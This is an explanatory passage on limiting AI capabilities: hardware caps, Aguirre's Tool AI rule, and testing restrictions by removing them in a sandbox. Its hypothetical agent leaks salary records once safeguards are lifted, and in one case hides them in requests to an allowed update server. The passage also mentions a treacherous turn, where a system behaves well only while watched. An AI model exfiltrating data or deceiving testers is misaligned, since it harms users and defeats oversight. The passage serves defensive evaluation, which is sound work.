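A developer could limit all of a system's abilities to roughly the human level instead of separating them. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes doing this mainly by limiting hardware, with figures based on estimates of what the brain can store and process. The table compares some of these figures with those for large language models, using estimates from *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

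| Resource | Proposed limit | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | About 10 Mb advised; over 10 Gb unsafe | Up to trillions of weights, or 2,000 gigabytes per trillion at 16 bits each |
| Working memory | Two or three pointers to stored items | Often 100,000 tokens or more of context |
| Operations per second | At most 10^17, an upper estimate for the brain | About 4 × 10^15 for the original GPT-4 to write at the speed of human thought |

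The storage limit would rule out every leading model. Trazzi and Yampolskiy don't clearly distinguish bits from bytes, but even if their upper figure means 10 gigabytes, it would hold only 5 billion 16-bit weights. The recommended 10 megabits would hold 625,000, an eighth as many as the smallest model in the experiments on plasticity loss. They chose the upper figure because compressed English Wikipedia takes up about 12 Gb, and an AI with permanent access to it would have an enormous advantage in knowledge. An AI with a web connection would have the same advantage without storing anything, so the limit works only if the developer also cuts that connection.

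The limit on operations is much looser. The original GPT-4 needed about 5.6 × 10^14 operations per token. At 10^17 operations per second, it could produce about 180 tokens per second, roughly 25 times the seven per second that Aguirre takes as the speed of human thought. Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that this limit isn't enough. An AI might use better algorithms than the brain does, and the brain didn't evolve to be efficient at modern tasks.

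Tasks that need long reasoning use far more computing. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 model used between 10^21 and 10^22 operations on each ARC puzzle, which a competent person can solve in perhaps 10 to 100 seconds. Capped at 10^17 operations per second, o3 would need between about 3 and 28 hours per puzzle, so it would be far slower than a person but could still solve it. If the developer also stopped it after ten minutes, it could perform at most 6 percent of the operations in the lower estimate. Combining a speed cap with a time cap can therefore remove an ability that neither cap would remove alone.

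Trazzi and Yampolskiy also propose limits in software. The developer could prevent the AI from rewriting its own code with a fixed rule or by encrypting the code. They also suggest giving the AI some human biases, though they warn developers to do so with caution. An AI with the planning fallacy, the tendency to plan too optimistically, might fail to plan a takeover. But it would also fail to plan a factory or a clinical trial, which is another example of Yudkowsky's problem of separability.

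They acknowledge that a system this constrained might not be generally intelligent at all. Their proposal also assumes an AI built much like a brain, and they note that a ban on self-improvement may conflict with letting people correct the system. The limits are set in terms of human resources, but experience with language models suggests that a machine can need far more storage than a person for one task and far less time for another. Software improvements also loosen any fixed cap. If efficiency triples each year, the same hardware can do about 240 times as much work after five years.

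### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would limit the combination of certain abilities in an AI system instead of capping each one. He describes artificial general intelligence as combining high levels of autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a wide range of tasks) and intelligence (doing mental work well). He proposes that people instead build powerful "Tool AI" that has at most two of these at a high level.

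A system can then be strong in two of the three properties. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does one job extremely well. A chatbot can answer questions on almost anything while a person supervises what it does. Aguirre would make developers who combine all three properties strictly liable for harm, so they would have to pay even if they weren't negligent. He would protect developers of more limited systems from this liability. He also wants hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Governments could enforce these caps through specialised chips because only a few companies make them.

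His proposal uses the fact that restrictions can act together. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous project succeeds with probability

autonomy × generality × intelligence,

where each property counts as 1 at full strength and 0.2 under a restriction. With all three restrictions, the chance of success is 0.8 percent. Lifting one raises it to 4 percent, lifting two raises it to 20 percent, and lifting all three raises it to 100 percent. Whichever restriction the developer keeps lowers the final figure by 80 points.

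The developer can therefore keep whichever restriction least reduces performance on the intended task. Restricting generality barely affects AlphaFold, which only has to predict protein structures. A general adviser has to know about many subjects, but it often doesn't need autonomy. By contrast, a cap on everything would make both systems worse at their main jobs.

A system with two of the properties needs only one more change to gain the third. Autonomy is probably the easiest to add because it may take only a new scaffold. Keeping it low therefore depends on controlling who can run the model. Competition also gives developers a reason to increase it. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that autonomy lagged behind the other properties, and several companies have since given their general models longer and more independent work.

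A person can also supply a missing property, as Alice does for the boxed AI: someone who carries out a chatbot's instructions provides the autonomy it lacks. The multiplication above would then give too low an estimate of the danger. Aguirre accepts that tools would still be disruptive and need careful management, but thinks people could govern those risks as they do with other powerful technologies. His rule is better suited to preventing an AI from acting by itself than to preventing people from misusing it.

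### Testing by removal

Before relying on restrictions, a developer has to test the system without them to find out which ones matter. The test should run in a sealed copy of the real setting, with invented data and a simulated network, so that no harm results if the system does something the restrictions were meant to prevent.

Suppose a company limits its software repair agent to 40 steps per job and blocks its internet access. In each of four settings, the company gives the agent 500 repair jobs and 500 instructions to send fake salary records to an outside address. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of repairs that succeed, followed by the percentage of attempts that leak the records.

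| | Internet blocked | Internet open |
|---|---|---|
| 40-step cap | 70 / 1 | 72 / 3 |
| No step cap | 81 / 2 | 84 / 38 |

Starting from full restriction, lifting the step cap adds 11 points to the repair score and opening the internet adds 2. Lifting both adds 14, so the interaction, meaning the increase beyond the sum of the separate effects, is 1 point. For leaks, the separate increases are 1 and 2 points, but lifting both restrictions adds 37, so the interaction is 34. A company that lifted each restriction separately would see almost no increase in leaks. It might conclude that neither restriction was needed, remove both, and end up with an agent that leaks the records in more than a third of attempts.

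The company would do best to drop the step cap and keep the internet block, which gives a repair rate of 81 percent and a leak rate of 2 percent. The block would then be its only strong protection. If someone misconfigured it, the leak rate would rise to 38 percent, compared with 3 percent if the step cap were still in place. Keeping the cap as a backup would lower the repair rate by 11 percentage points, which could be reasonable if a leak would be very expensive.

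Small differences in such a table may be due to chance. With 500 attempts per setting, the company can't tell a leak rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent. Even if it saw no leaks, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6 percent.

Testing pairs takes more work than testing single restrictions, but much less than testing every combination. With ten restrictions, there are 1,024 combinations to test, while testing the fully restricted system, each single removal and each pair takes 56 tests. The company should also test the system with every restriction lifted, because some effects appear only when three or more are gone. In the illustration of Aguirre's proposal, lifting any two restrictions raises the chance of success to 20 percent, and lifting all three raises it to 100 percent.

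A low score on the unwanted task is reassuring only if the system used its full ability. The model may have refused because of its training, so the company should also test a version without that training, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. A very capable system might also recognise the test and behave well until its restrictions were removed, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest keeping logs that the AI can't erase and keeping it unaware that it is being observed. The logs would help testers see how it reached its result, but hiding the observation gets harder as systems learn more about how people test them.

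A new model can change a system's results even when the restrictions stay the same. Aguirre reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56 percent on a test of graduate-level science, while o1 and o3, which the company trained to reason at length, scored 78 and 88 percent. A new tool can change the results as much if it replaces something the developer has blocked.

A larger budget alone may let the agent get around a restriction, since it can repeat an attempt that rarely succeeds until it does. The company should therefore repeat every test in the table whenever it changes the model, the tools or the budget. Suppose it installs a stronger model, and leaks with the internet blocked and no step cap rise from 2 to 19 percent. In the logs, it finds that the new model hides the records in requests to a software update server, which the block had always let through. The company can restore the step cap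 while it closes that route, then run the test again.
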